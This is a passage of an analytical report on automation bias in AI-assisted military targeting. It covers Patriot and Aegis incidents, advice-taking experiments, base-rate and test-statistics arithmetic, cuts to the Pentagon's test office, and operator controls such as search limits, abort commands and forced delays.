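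The Navy's approach had already failed in a different way. In July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported it as a descending military one. The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

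A ship's crew has also shot down an aircraft from its own side. On December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea and hit one. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile from the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group then attacking ships there. The U.S. Navy blamed poor joint training, a lack of cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup", which means subordinates speaking up when a superior is making a mistake. The crew had more time than the Patriot crews, but Air Force Times (2025) reported that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first word of the engagement.

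The comparison shows that an operator's freedom to overrule a machine depends on doctrine, staffing and training as well as on the controls. There were too few accidents to tell which service's approach is safer. The two systems also had different jobs, since ballistic missiles leave less time for discussion than most threats to a ship.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accident reports cannot show how often people follow bad advice, because nobody investigates the times when they reject it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tried to measure this in an experiment with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Sweden. The samples in Russia and China included only city dwellers.

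Participants had to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by looking at its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with only part of the aircraft visible and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

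Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Among those who received AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People who had failed every practice round switched answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores.

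These figures measure willingness to take advice, and only part of that is automation bias. The advice was right about half the time, so many switches were improvements. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. The upper end of the curve is uncertain because few participants had much background in AI, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both knowledge questions correctly. When the adviser was said to be well tested, participants switched most often for a human, so they did not always prefer the machine.

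The participants in the earlier survey were also civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To isolate automation bias, they looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. When the AI gave wrong advice, the estimated chance of switching to it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but whether the adviser was human made little difference to them.

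This is encouraging evidence that future officers can treat a machine's advice with some care, but weaker evidence that military training is the reason. The civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit. The cadets also got 77 per cent correct in practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians, although the estimate adjusts for that.

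Neither experiment recreates the experience of Patriot crews, who had learned to trust their system over years in which it seemed to work well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A ten-round survey with advice that is wrong half the time may therefore understate automation bias. It also cannot detect errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

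### When most alerts are false

Even a careful operator can misjudge how likely an alert is to be right. Suppose a classifier examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It catches 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other objects. That produces 95 true alerts and 495 false ones, so only 16 per cent of the alerts are right.

The general formula, in which the base rate is the share of objects that are real targets, is:

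share of alerts that are right = (catch rate × base rate) ÷ (catch rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With the numbers above, this is 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 0.16. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise the classifier as 95 per cent accurate, because it labels 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly. If its engineers tested it on a set in which half the objects were targets, 95 per cent of its alerts would have been right. An operator who learned to trust the software on that set would be badly misled by the same software in the field.

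Parasuraman and Riley used base rates to explain why people ignore alarms, but the danger here is that an officer approves them. If one officer has to clear all 590 alerts in a 12-hour shift, each gets about 73 seconds. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the officer would need more than eight shifts to clear them all. Commanders can add reviewers, accept fewer targets or shorten the check, and shortening the check is the easiest option at the time.

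Software has already reduced the number of people needed per target. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven software to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison covers output but not how well anyone checked the results. Kahn and colleagues also think that early accounts of Israeli officers having only seconds to judge each Lavender target were probably wrong.

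The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights in the 2003 Iraq war, a base rate of more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights. US units made only 11 Patriot engagements, including those two, so 18 per cent of their engagements hit friendly aircraft. The rate per flight is only a rough guide to how often the system erred, because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several.

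### Would people do better without the machine?

Distrusting a weapon system can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. The crew of the Vincennes had the right information from Aegis and acted against it. Hawley criticizes Patriot but thinks a mass missile attack would overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling each engagement. In Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

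It is unclear how common such distrust is. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make such rejection far more common than automation bias. But that figure looks too high. They say the advice in these trials contradicted the participant's first answer, yet the number of trials is close to the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice. They also count anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice, so a cadet whose first answer was correct and matched the advice may have been counted as rejecting it.

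Defenders of these systems also point out, correctly, that unaided people misidentify targets. In the same war in which Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. The fair comparison is between people with the machine and people without it. We can make a rough version of that comparison with the base-rate example if we assume that an officer judges any object correctly 77 per cent of the time, as the cadets did in practice.

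| Who decides | Real targets approved | False targets approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone, judging all 10,000 objects | 77 | 2,277 | 3% |
| Classifier, with an officer who approves every alert | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Classifier, with an officer who judges each alert independently | 73 | 114 | 39% |

The officer alone does worst, because even a fairly good judge makes thousands of mistakes when almost nothing in view is a target. The officer and classifier together do best, although they miss 22 of the real targets that the classifier found. Any one of those could be the missile that kills an air defence crew, whereas a force choosing targets for its own attack can often wait. Even with a conscientious officer, most approvals would still be wrong, so an army would need far better evidence before attacking.

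The 39 per cent figure also depends on the officer and the classifier making unrelated mistakes. But camouflage or bad light that misleads the classifier may well mislead a person looking at the same image. An officer who sees the classifier's answer first may also stop looking for reasons to disagree. The more often that happens, the closer the result comes to that of the officer who approves everything.

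## What can testing show before a weapon is fielded?

Testing and evaluation checks whether a weapon meets its specification and works for its users in realistic conditions. It measures a classifier's catch rate and false-alarm rate, and can show where a weapon becomes unreliable and how crews behave when it makes mistakes. It provides much weaker evidence that a rare disaster will not happen, or that the weapon will work against an enemy who has studied it.

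### From training images to combat

Engineers begin with the data and the model. For the loitering munition that hunts armoured vehicles, they would count the model's mistakes on labelled images kept out of its training. If they break the results down by terrain, light and weather, they may find that the model does well in fields and badly among buildings, or that hardly any of the images show buildings. Either finding shows where a crew that strayed beyond the approved conditions could not rely on the model. Engineers should also check whether the model's confidence score drops in such places, because if it doesn't, the operator's screen will give no warning.

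In simulation, the munition can fly thousands of missions, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a hunt for tanks in a street full of cars. Testers can break the rules that a hurried crew might break and see whether the munition abandons its search or attacks a lorry. But a simulator contains only what its makers thought to put in it. The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees realistic trials, accepts in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing cannot cover every combat scenario. It wants testers to keep comparing a simulator's predictions with the results of physical tests.

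Testers run integration tests once the model is installed in the weapon. A model that did well on sharp images may now receive blurred ones from a camera that shakes in flight. Davidovic and Regan, in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, recommend testing algorithms together as well as separately, because one algorithm's output may be another's input. Testers can also find controls that are easy to misuse. If Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown is right, testing every combination of firing mode and launcher status could have exposed the danger of the "ready" order, though somebody would still have had to warn the crews.

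Trials with real crews are the most direct test for misuse. Testers can mix wrong recommendations in with right ones, count how many of the wrong ones the crew accepts, and time how long the crew takes to check each recommendation. They can also survey the crew about workload, fatigue and frustration. DOT&E considers surveys often the only way to measure these. Davidovic and Regan say testers may need to repeat the trials with people who have had different training. The results can help shape crew training. However, soldiers who know testers are watching are probably more careful than they would be in the third week of a battle.

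In red-teaming, testers play the adversary. They set out decoys, jam the radio, try to break into the software, and attempt attacks such as data poisoning and spoofing (sending false signals to a sensor). They can also play a careless user who presses buttons in the wrong order. The red team needs a broad remit. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a hypothetical robot. One team looks for familiar software flaws, while a safety board checks the mechanical parts. Both are satisfied, but neither discovers that a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously.

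Monitoring continues after fielding because some misuse develops only as users gain experience with the weapon. Logs might show that officers now approve in five seconds what took them a minute in the first month, or that units have started launching at dusk. Such monitoring requires the weapon to send data back, and a munition that destroys itself after losing its radio link may leave no record of what its camera recorded.

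### Why models fail in unfamiliar conditions

Training adjusts millions of numbers in a model until it labels most of the training images correctly. This does not give the model a general concept of a tank or ensure that it will label very different images correctly. It may learn to identify tanks by a dark outline against pale grass, and then fail on asphalt. Many classifiers have to choose among the labels they were trained on, so they will assign one even to an unfamiliar object such as a refuse lorry, sometimes with high confidence, whereas a soldier who had never seen one would at least notice that it was new.

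Training on more varied images helps, but it may not be enough. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a weapon whose developers train its model on images of many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust the model, they keep the version that performs best in Europe. The model can gradually get worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical images, and the developers don't notice because they never test it there. The example is hypothetical, and armed forces publish very little about how their fielded models perform in new places.

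Testers also cannot safely infer how a model will behave in untested conditions from its results in similar ones. If a control fin holds at 100 and at 200 kilometres per hour, an engineer can reasonably expect it to hold at 150. But a model that succeeds in fog and succeeds at dusk may still fail in fog at dusk. Kapusta and colleagues warn that small changes in the input can cause chaotic changes in the output, and that typically no formal theory guarantees a model's behaviour.

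Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Ten types of vehicle, five terrains, four times of day and five kinds of weather make 1,000 combinations, even without varying camouflage. DOT&E favours design of experiments, a statistical method for choosing the trials that yield the most information. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but conclusions about untested combinations still depend on performance changing in a fairly regular way between the tested ones, which may not be true of a brittle model.

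### What a clean record proves

Suppose the munition completes n trials without attacking a wrong object. Its failure rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

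After 300 trials without a failure, the army can say with 95 per cent confidence that the munition fails less than 1 per cent of the time (3/300). A 1 per cent failure rate would still mean about 50 wrong strikes in 5,000 launches. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the army needs about 30,000 clean trials, which would take 300 days at 100 trials a day. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Live firings are expensive, and 20 clean ones would show only that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent.

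The Patriot figures show how hard it is to rule out a rare accident through testing. In Iraq, Patriot crews shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 friendly flights. To show beforehand that the rate would be lower than that, testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without a shootdown, more than coalition aircraft made in the whole war.

Misuse is easier to measure when it is common. If a weapon's crews accepted wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time, as the West Point cadets did, 300 trials with wrong advice would produce about 25 errors. That would be enough for testers to see the problem, and to compare two screen designs if the difference between them was large.

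The 3/n rule applies only if the trials are independent. If testers fly the munition 30 times past each of the same ten vehicles, on the same range in the same week, they have 300 results but perhaps little more information than ten trials would give. With ten trials, the bound is about 26 per cent.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the battle. Suppose the munition's failure rate is much higher in towns, and the army holds few of its trials there:

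| Setting | True failure rate | Share of trials | Share of battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 0.1% | 95% | 50% |
| Towns | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Both together | | 0.6% failure rate | 5% failure rate |

The munition has about a 15 per cent chance of getting through 300 such trials without a failure. The army would then announce a failure rate below 1 per cent, which is true of the trials, but the rate in the war would be about 5 per cent. A more careful report would give a separate upper bound on the failure rate for each setting. Only 15 of the 300 trials took place in towns, so the bound there is about 18 per cent, and a commander who saw that figure might hesitate.

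An enemy can make a munition fail more often in combat than it did in trials by choosing the conditions. Once enemy crews learn that the munition performs poorly in towns, they will move their tanks there. If they find a paint pattern that makes it fail every time, they will paint every tank, and the failure rate will approach 100 per cent however many trials the munition passed. Red-teaming may find the pattern first. But a red team's attacks are not a random sample of what an enemy will try, so 300 failed attacks do not mean that the next attack has less than a 1 per cent chance of working.

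### Testing again after an update

Engineers may retrain the model to recognise the painted tanks, but the 300 clean trials tested the old version. Retraining changes numbers that the model uses for many kinds of object, so the new version may be worse at telling lorries from armoured vehicles. Engineers can cheaply test it on stored images, but live trials are expensive to repeat. If they keep adjusting the model to pass the same set of images, its results on that set become a poor guide to how it will perform elsewhere.

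If the army updated the munition every week and ran 300 live trials on each version, it would run 15,600 trials a year. Even with no failures, those trials would be evidence only that each version's failure rate was below 1 per cent. Some models also keep learning while in use, and Davidovic and Regan observe that each new version of such a model may in effect be a new weapon.

Davidovic and Regan propose modular testing throughout a weapon's life, in which a change triggers new tests only of the parts it might affect. Clear rules, written in advance, would specify which changes to the software, training data, use or surroundings require which tests, and when the whole process has to start again. They suggest that the same changes could also prompt a new legal weapons review. A munition with a new battery might need only a flight test, while one moved from farmland to desert might need new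 model checks and field trials. They would also have testers compare the weapon with the alternatives, including people and simpler machines, because a system that works fairly well may still be worse than what it replaces.

Retesting only the parts affected by a change is more practical than repeating every test, but it requires knowing which parts those are. A better model might need new crew trials even if the operator's screen stays the same, because automation bias might lead crews to check the model less. Davidovic and Regan acknowledge that a "new" environment is hard to define, and they leave the thresholds to whoever writes the rules.

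### The Responsible AI Toolkit

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit turns many of these concerns into questions for project teams. The part on testing, *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, covers whether a team has tested each component alone and all of them together. It also covers whether the system can withstand hostile inputs, poisoned data, changing conditions and "Human error and unintended or malicious use", and whether end users understand how the system produces its outputs and what those outputs mean. The toolkit suggests red-teaming, rewards for people who find flaws, and fuzzing, which means feeding software malformed inputs to see what breaks.

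For systems already in use, the *RAI Toolkit* recommends monitoring for misuse, unintended uses and loss of skill among users. Teams should be able to switch off a misbehaving system or return it to an earlier version, and should record near misses so other projects can learn from them.

These are good questions, but they come with no pass mark or minimum number of trials. Combining human error and malicious use in one question is also risky, because they need different tests. A team could answer yes after a month of attacking its own software, without ever having watched a tired crew use it.

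The toolkit may also have lost influence. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered its AI office to align all existing AI guidance with a new strategy based on speed.

### Cuts at the operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The armed services conduct the trials, and DOT&E independently assesses them for the defence secretary and Congress.

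In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He said this would remove redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and would save $300 million a year. The order cut most of the office's civilian jobs, though counts of the earlier staff differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, while a defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff.

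The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense reports that one of the gaps in expertise was in electronic warfare, which matters for any weapon meant to work despite jamming.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Democrats who oppose the cuts, cited more of GAO's figures in an August letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). DOT&E went from overseeing 265 programmes to 173, though Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the removals. The office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field. Some of the office's staff feared the services could use that route to avoid realistic testing.

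Outsiders can now see less of the office's work as well. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had removed its public annual reports from its website.

None of this proves that a dangerous weapon has reached the troops. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* points out that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cuts might lower the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety. But fewer testers are also less likely to find and document a fault, so the lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring.

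Congress may restore some testing capacity. The House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a bill dated December 8, 2026, has sections on DOT&E's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports and regional test hubs. *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposal from earlier in 2026, included a programme for reporting AI incidents and new rules on quickly retesting AI systems that influence the use of force. Neither text is law yet.

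### Field early or test first?

In the January memorandum, Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is now the greater risk. The memorandum calls for the newest AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release, for operator feedback within days, and for updates faster than the enemy can adapt. A board that meets monthly can waive testing requirements and other rules not set by statute.

There is a serious argument for fielding a weapon before testing is complete. A two-year test programme may certify a weapon against jamming that the enemy no longer uses. Only combat provides the real mixture of terrain, weather and enemy tricks. Soldiers may also die while they wait for a better weapon. Testing can delay delivery, especially when it reveals problems late. GAO thinks testing could speed up delivery if testers joined projects earlier, and the Pentagon has agreed to revise its testing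 policies by the end of 2026.

Combat is a poor place to test a weapon, though. If a munition dives on a lorry behind enemy lines, the crew that launched it may record a destroyed tank, and nobody will check. The people who know about the mistake may be dead or unable to report it to the developers. A drone that keeps crashing will soon be noticed, but a rare and terrible error may take thousands of launches to discover. Frequent updates make such errors harder to find, because each version is used less before it is replaced.

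Early fielding therefore makes most sense where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, such as with an interceptor that attacks other drones over empty fields. It is much harder to justify for a weapon that picks targets near civilians, who would be put at risk by the experiment without having agreed to it.

Davidovic and Regan describe two ways to learn from real conditions at lower risk. An army can field a weapon gradually, starting with its safest functions and allowing more as evidence accumulates. It can also use shadow testing, in which the software runs on real missions and records what it would have attacked, but has no ability to fire. The munition's model could run on an ordinary reconnaissance drone for a month before anyone attached it to a warhead. People would still have to find out what the objects it selected really were. Shadow testing would also reveal little about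 automation bias, because crews have no reason to rely on software that cannot fire.

### Testing and abuse

Testers generally assume that the people in charge want the weapon to hit lawful targets. When that is true, testing can catch many malfunctions and, if the trials include real crews, many kinds of misuse. Red-teaming can expose some of the ways an outsider might fool or take over the weapon, but it can't prevent a militia from stealing a working weapon.

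Testing does very little to prevent abuse, because testers compare a weapon with its specification, and the people who intend the abuse may have written that specification. Testing may also make abuse deadlier by improving the weapon's accuracy.

Test results can still provide useful evidence of what a commander knew. A commander who has read that a munition mistakes lorries for tanks in towns cannot easily claim later that hitting a lorry in a town was an honest error. Testers might also notice that a trial plan lists crowds or civilian cars as targets. They would then need a way to report it outside the chain of command, and some protection if they did.

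## Which operator controls and training prevent misuse?

The most dependable controls against misuse are limits the crew sets before launch on what a weapon may attack, where, and for how long, because these work even when nobody is monitoring the weapon. Human approval and abort commands help only if the operator has the time and information to use them. Experiments with showing operators explanations and confidence scores have had mixed results, and there is little direct evidence about which kinds of training work.

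### Limits on target, area and time

A weapon with these limits compares what its sensors detect with a library of approved targets, and does not attack anything that doesn't match. Its software also stores a search area and a time limit. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), which former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how American weapons have used such limits. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, released a homing torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. The risk of a mistake was very low, because the mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines would have known to avoid the minefields.

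Battlefields on land are rarely as empty as the deep ocean. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed LOCAAS, a munition that could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) for mobile missile launchers. It did well in tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it. According to CNAS, they feared unintended attacks, especially if the search area or mission length increased.

Limiting the area a munition searches makes it less likely to mistake another vehicle for its target. Suppose a munition designed to find tanks mistakes 1 per cent of the lorries it passes for tanks, and there are two lorries per square kilometre. If it searched 160 square kilometres, it would pass 320 lorries, and its chance of making no false match would be 0.99^320, or about 4 per cent. If it searched five square kilometres, it would pass ten lorries, and the chance would be about 90 per cent. This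 rough calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the munition searches the whole area.

A small search area is less useful when the intelligence is old, so a commander who wants one needs a recent sighting. Tanks moving at 30 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of their last known position after ten minutes, an area of 79 square kilometres. After 20 minutes the radius doubles and the area quadruples to 314 square kilometres.

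These limits can still fail. A false satellite-navigation signal could shift the search area, and civilians could enter it after launch. The target class can also be too broad, as Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was in 2003. A hurried crew might draw the search area too large, so the software should cap its size or require a superior's consent to enlarge it.

Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, argues that people exercise much of their control over a weapon by setting its task and constraints before it flies, and that looking only at the moment it selects a target misses most of the human decisions. This argument is persuasive for CAPTOR, but less so for a munition over a town, where the facts behind the crew's limits may change within minutes.

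### Approval before each attack

Under this control, the software finds and identifies a target, then waits for a person to authorise the attack. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested this division of work on 12 experienced pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to follow a flight path, reset warning lights and gauges, and attack ground targets that each needed a particular weapon. They flew three four-minute runs entirely by hand and two six-minute runs with automated targeting. The computer found and identified the targets in both automated runs, but it fired the weapon in only one of them and left the pilot to release it in the other.

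Pilots responded to lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average when they controlled weapon release, compared with 3.81 seconds when the computer fired. But they followed the flight path most accurately when targeting was fully automated, and least accurately when they did everything by hand. They reported no difference in workload.

Hancock concluded that the results supported leaving the final release to pilots. But the results are weak evidence that this prevents wrong attacks, because the pilots made very few targeting errors in any condition. In the fully automated run, the pilots also had to remember how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed, which may have slowed their responses to the gauges. Six minutes is also too short to show how boredom affects a crew.

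People who make the final decision can still defer to a machine. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations in which participants identified people as enemies or civilians, then heard an AI-controlled robot's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. They were less willing to reverse an identification of a civilian than of an enemy, so the random advice may have led them to wrongly spare enemies more often than to wrongly kill civilians. Making their own judgement first was not enough to protect them from bad advice.

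Another way to divide the work is to let software handle clear cases and send doubtful ones to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a 2026 study of civilian tasks, examined 122 items on which a model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, and people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. For targeting, this suggests that an officer should judge a doubtful image before seeing the software's label. If the officer and the software disagree, a second officer could examine the evidence without knowing either answer, which might work better than asking the first to reconsider.

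All of this takes time that air defence crews may not have. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, found that these crews often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to authorise force. Requiring their approval then adds a button press but gives them little opportunity to notice a mistake.

### Supervision and the power to abort

An operator with an abort control can stop an attack that has already begun. A stop order takes time to work, and the weapon keeps moving in the meantime:

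distance travelled = speed × (link delay + human reaction time)

A munition flying at 40 metres per second travels 40 × (2 + 5), or 280 metres, during a 2-second link delay and a 5-second operator reaction. The link delay includes the time for the picture to reach the operator and for the order to abort to return. If the operator can tell a lorry from a tank only when the munition is 250 metres away, the munition will hit the lorry 0.75 seconds before the order takes effect. The munition also needs room to turn away, so the operator must be able to identify the target when the munition is more than 280 metres from it.

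One operator may have to watch several weapons. The last column below shows what happens if ten munitions need attention at once and the operator takes five seconds for each. The stop order for the tenth takes effect after 52 seconds.

| Speed | One munition to watch | Last of ten munitions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 metres per second | 105 m | 780 m |
| 40 metres per second | 280 m | 2,080 m |
| 250 metres per second | 1,750 m | 13,000 m |

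Designers can give operators more time to check a target with a slower approach, a camera that identifies objects from further away, or a munition that circles until the operator has looked. None of these would help with the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle. CNAS calculates that supervising them all would take 40 operators. The submunitions strike within seconds of release, so the last realistic chance to stop the attack is before the bomb releases them.

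A five-second reaction also assumes that the operator is already paying attention. Bode describes air defence operators who have nothing useful to do until they must act very quickly. Schraagen adds that people who seldom have to correct automation lose the skills to take over from it, and that better automation makes a successful takeover less likely. If an inattentive operator needs 20 seconds, the munition in the example travels 880 metres.

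Jamming can prevent an abort order from reaching the weapon. A commander who expects jamming should launch only an attack that would be acceptable even if nobody could stop it.

### Automatic shutdown

The weapon can also stop itself, commonly by breaking off its attack when a regular signal from the control station fails to arrive for a set period. If that period is ten seconds, a munition flying at 40 metres per second covers 400 metres before it reacts. A shorter period would reduce that distance but cause more needless shutdowns when the signal drops briefly.

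A time limit works without a communications link because the clock is on board the weapon. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a rule in the US directive that a weapon should end an engagement or seek further operator input if it cannot complete the engagement as the operator intended. A weapon that has lost its link can only end the engagement.

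Last mile autonomy is meant to let a drone finish its attack despite jamming, so it conflicts with a safeguard that shuts the drone down when it loses signal. An enemy with a good jammer could disable every munition that has this safeguard, so an army under heavy jamming will be tempted to turn the safeguard off. A reasonable compromise is to let the weapon continue only against a target that an operator confirmed before the link failed, and to end any wider search. The confirmed target may still move away or surrender after the link fails.

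Engineers must also decide what a munition does after shutdown. One that dives into the ground may hit a house, and one that lands without exploding leaves a live warhead for somebody to find. Before launch, the crew therefore needs to choose a safe place for it to come down.

### What the operator's screen shows

Recent experiments give little support to the hope, often held by designers, that general explanations of why the software chose a target will help operators catch more mistakes, though most of these experiments involve civilian work. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made parole decisions with AI advice. They agreed with the AI 58.9 per cent of the time without explanations and 56.6 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The measure counted agreement with both right and wrong advice, so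 explanations might still have changed which advice people accepted.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found a possible reason why explanations help less than expected. Participants generally welcomed them, but eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They accepted about as many suggestions as before. An officer could likewise read the software's reasons for choosing a target and spend less time looking at the target.

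Explanations stop people from blindly accepting an AI's advice only if they make checking it easier or more worthwhile than trusting it, according to research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026). A targeting tool might show the camera image beside the stored image it matched, with the time each was taken. An officer can check those in seconds, which is easier than verifying a paragraph about the model's reasoning.

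Confidence scores can be unreliable because modern neural networks often give high confidence to wrong predictions, as *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. The review also cites studies in which well-presented uncertainty improved decisions. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested participants who chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with advice from software that was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants used the advice more accurately when they could see how the software had calculated it, but showing them the software's confidence made no such difference.

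Telling operators where a system fails may be more useful than showing them a confidence score. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, 98 students identified ships through a simulated periscope with help from an automated adviser. The adviser was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Meaningful communication from the adviser helped the students judge when to trust it, but making it seem more human did not. A munition's display could similarly warn operators that nobody has tested the model in towns.

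The evidence for showing operators the current mode comes more from accidents than from experiments. If Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown is right, a warning, next to the "ready" command, that the launcher would fire immediately might have saved the pilot.

### Forced delays

Some designs deliberately slow the operator down. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". A targeting tool might hide its recommendation until the officer enters a judgement, or prompt the officer for a reason the recommendation could be wrong.

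In one-off decisions, these methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, according to the research review in *AI Watchdog* (2026). But the review cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias in judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Users tend to find the most effective methods frustrating, so a tired crew may look for ways around them.

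Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, used a task closer to a military setting. Seventeen participants watched a simulated drone's view and had about two and a half seconds to decide whether each object was a target. A coloured marker showed an AI's assessment, either instantly or after a delay. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 50.2 per cent of the time with the instant marker and 61.1 per cent with the delayed one.

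The delay may not explain all of that difference, because the slower AI was also more accurate overall. But people generally rely more on accurate automation, so the higher accuracy might have hidden some of the delay's benefit. Baker and colleagues also combined the participants' answers into simulated teams. When the AI was wrong, teams of eight reached 74 per cent accuracy with the instant marker and 100 per cent with the delayed one. With the instant marker, participants tended to make the same mistakes, so adding people corrected fewer of them. A second reviewer who sees the same prompt at the same moment may therefore add little protection.

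A long enough delay also limits the pace of targeting. If the approve button stayed locked for the ten minutes a proper check takes, one officer could approve at most 72 targets in a 12-hour shift. Commanders would then have to add reviewers or accept fewer targets. The lock would not ensure that officers used the ten minutes well.

### Training crews and commanders

West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians did. This suggests that training may help, but Kahn and colleagues did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. A person's background in AI made no significant difference in their statistical model, so teaching crews more about how AI works may matter less than giving them practice in making decisions with it.

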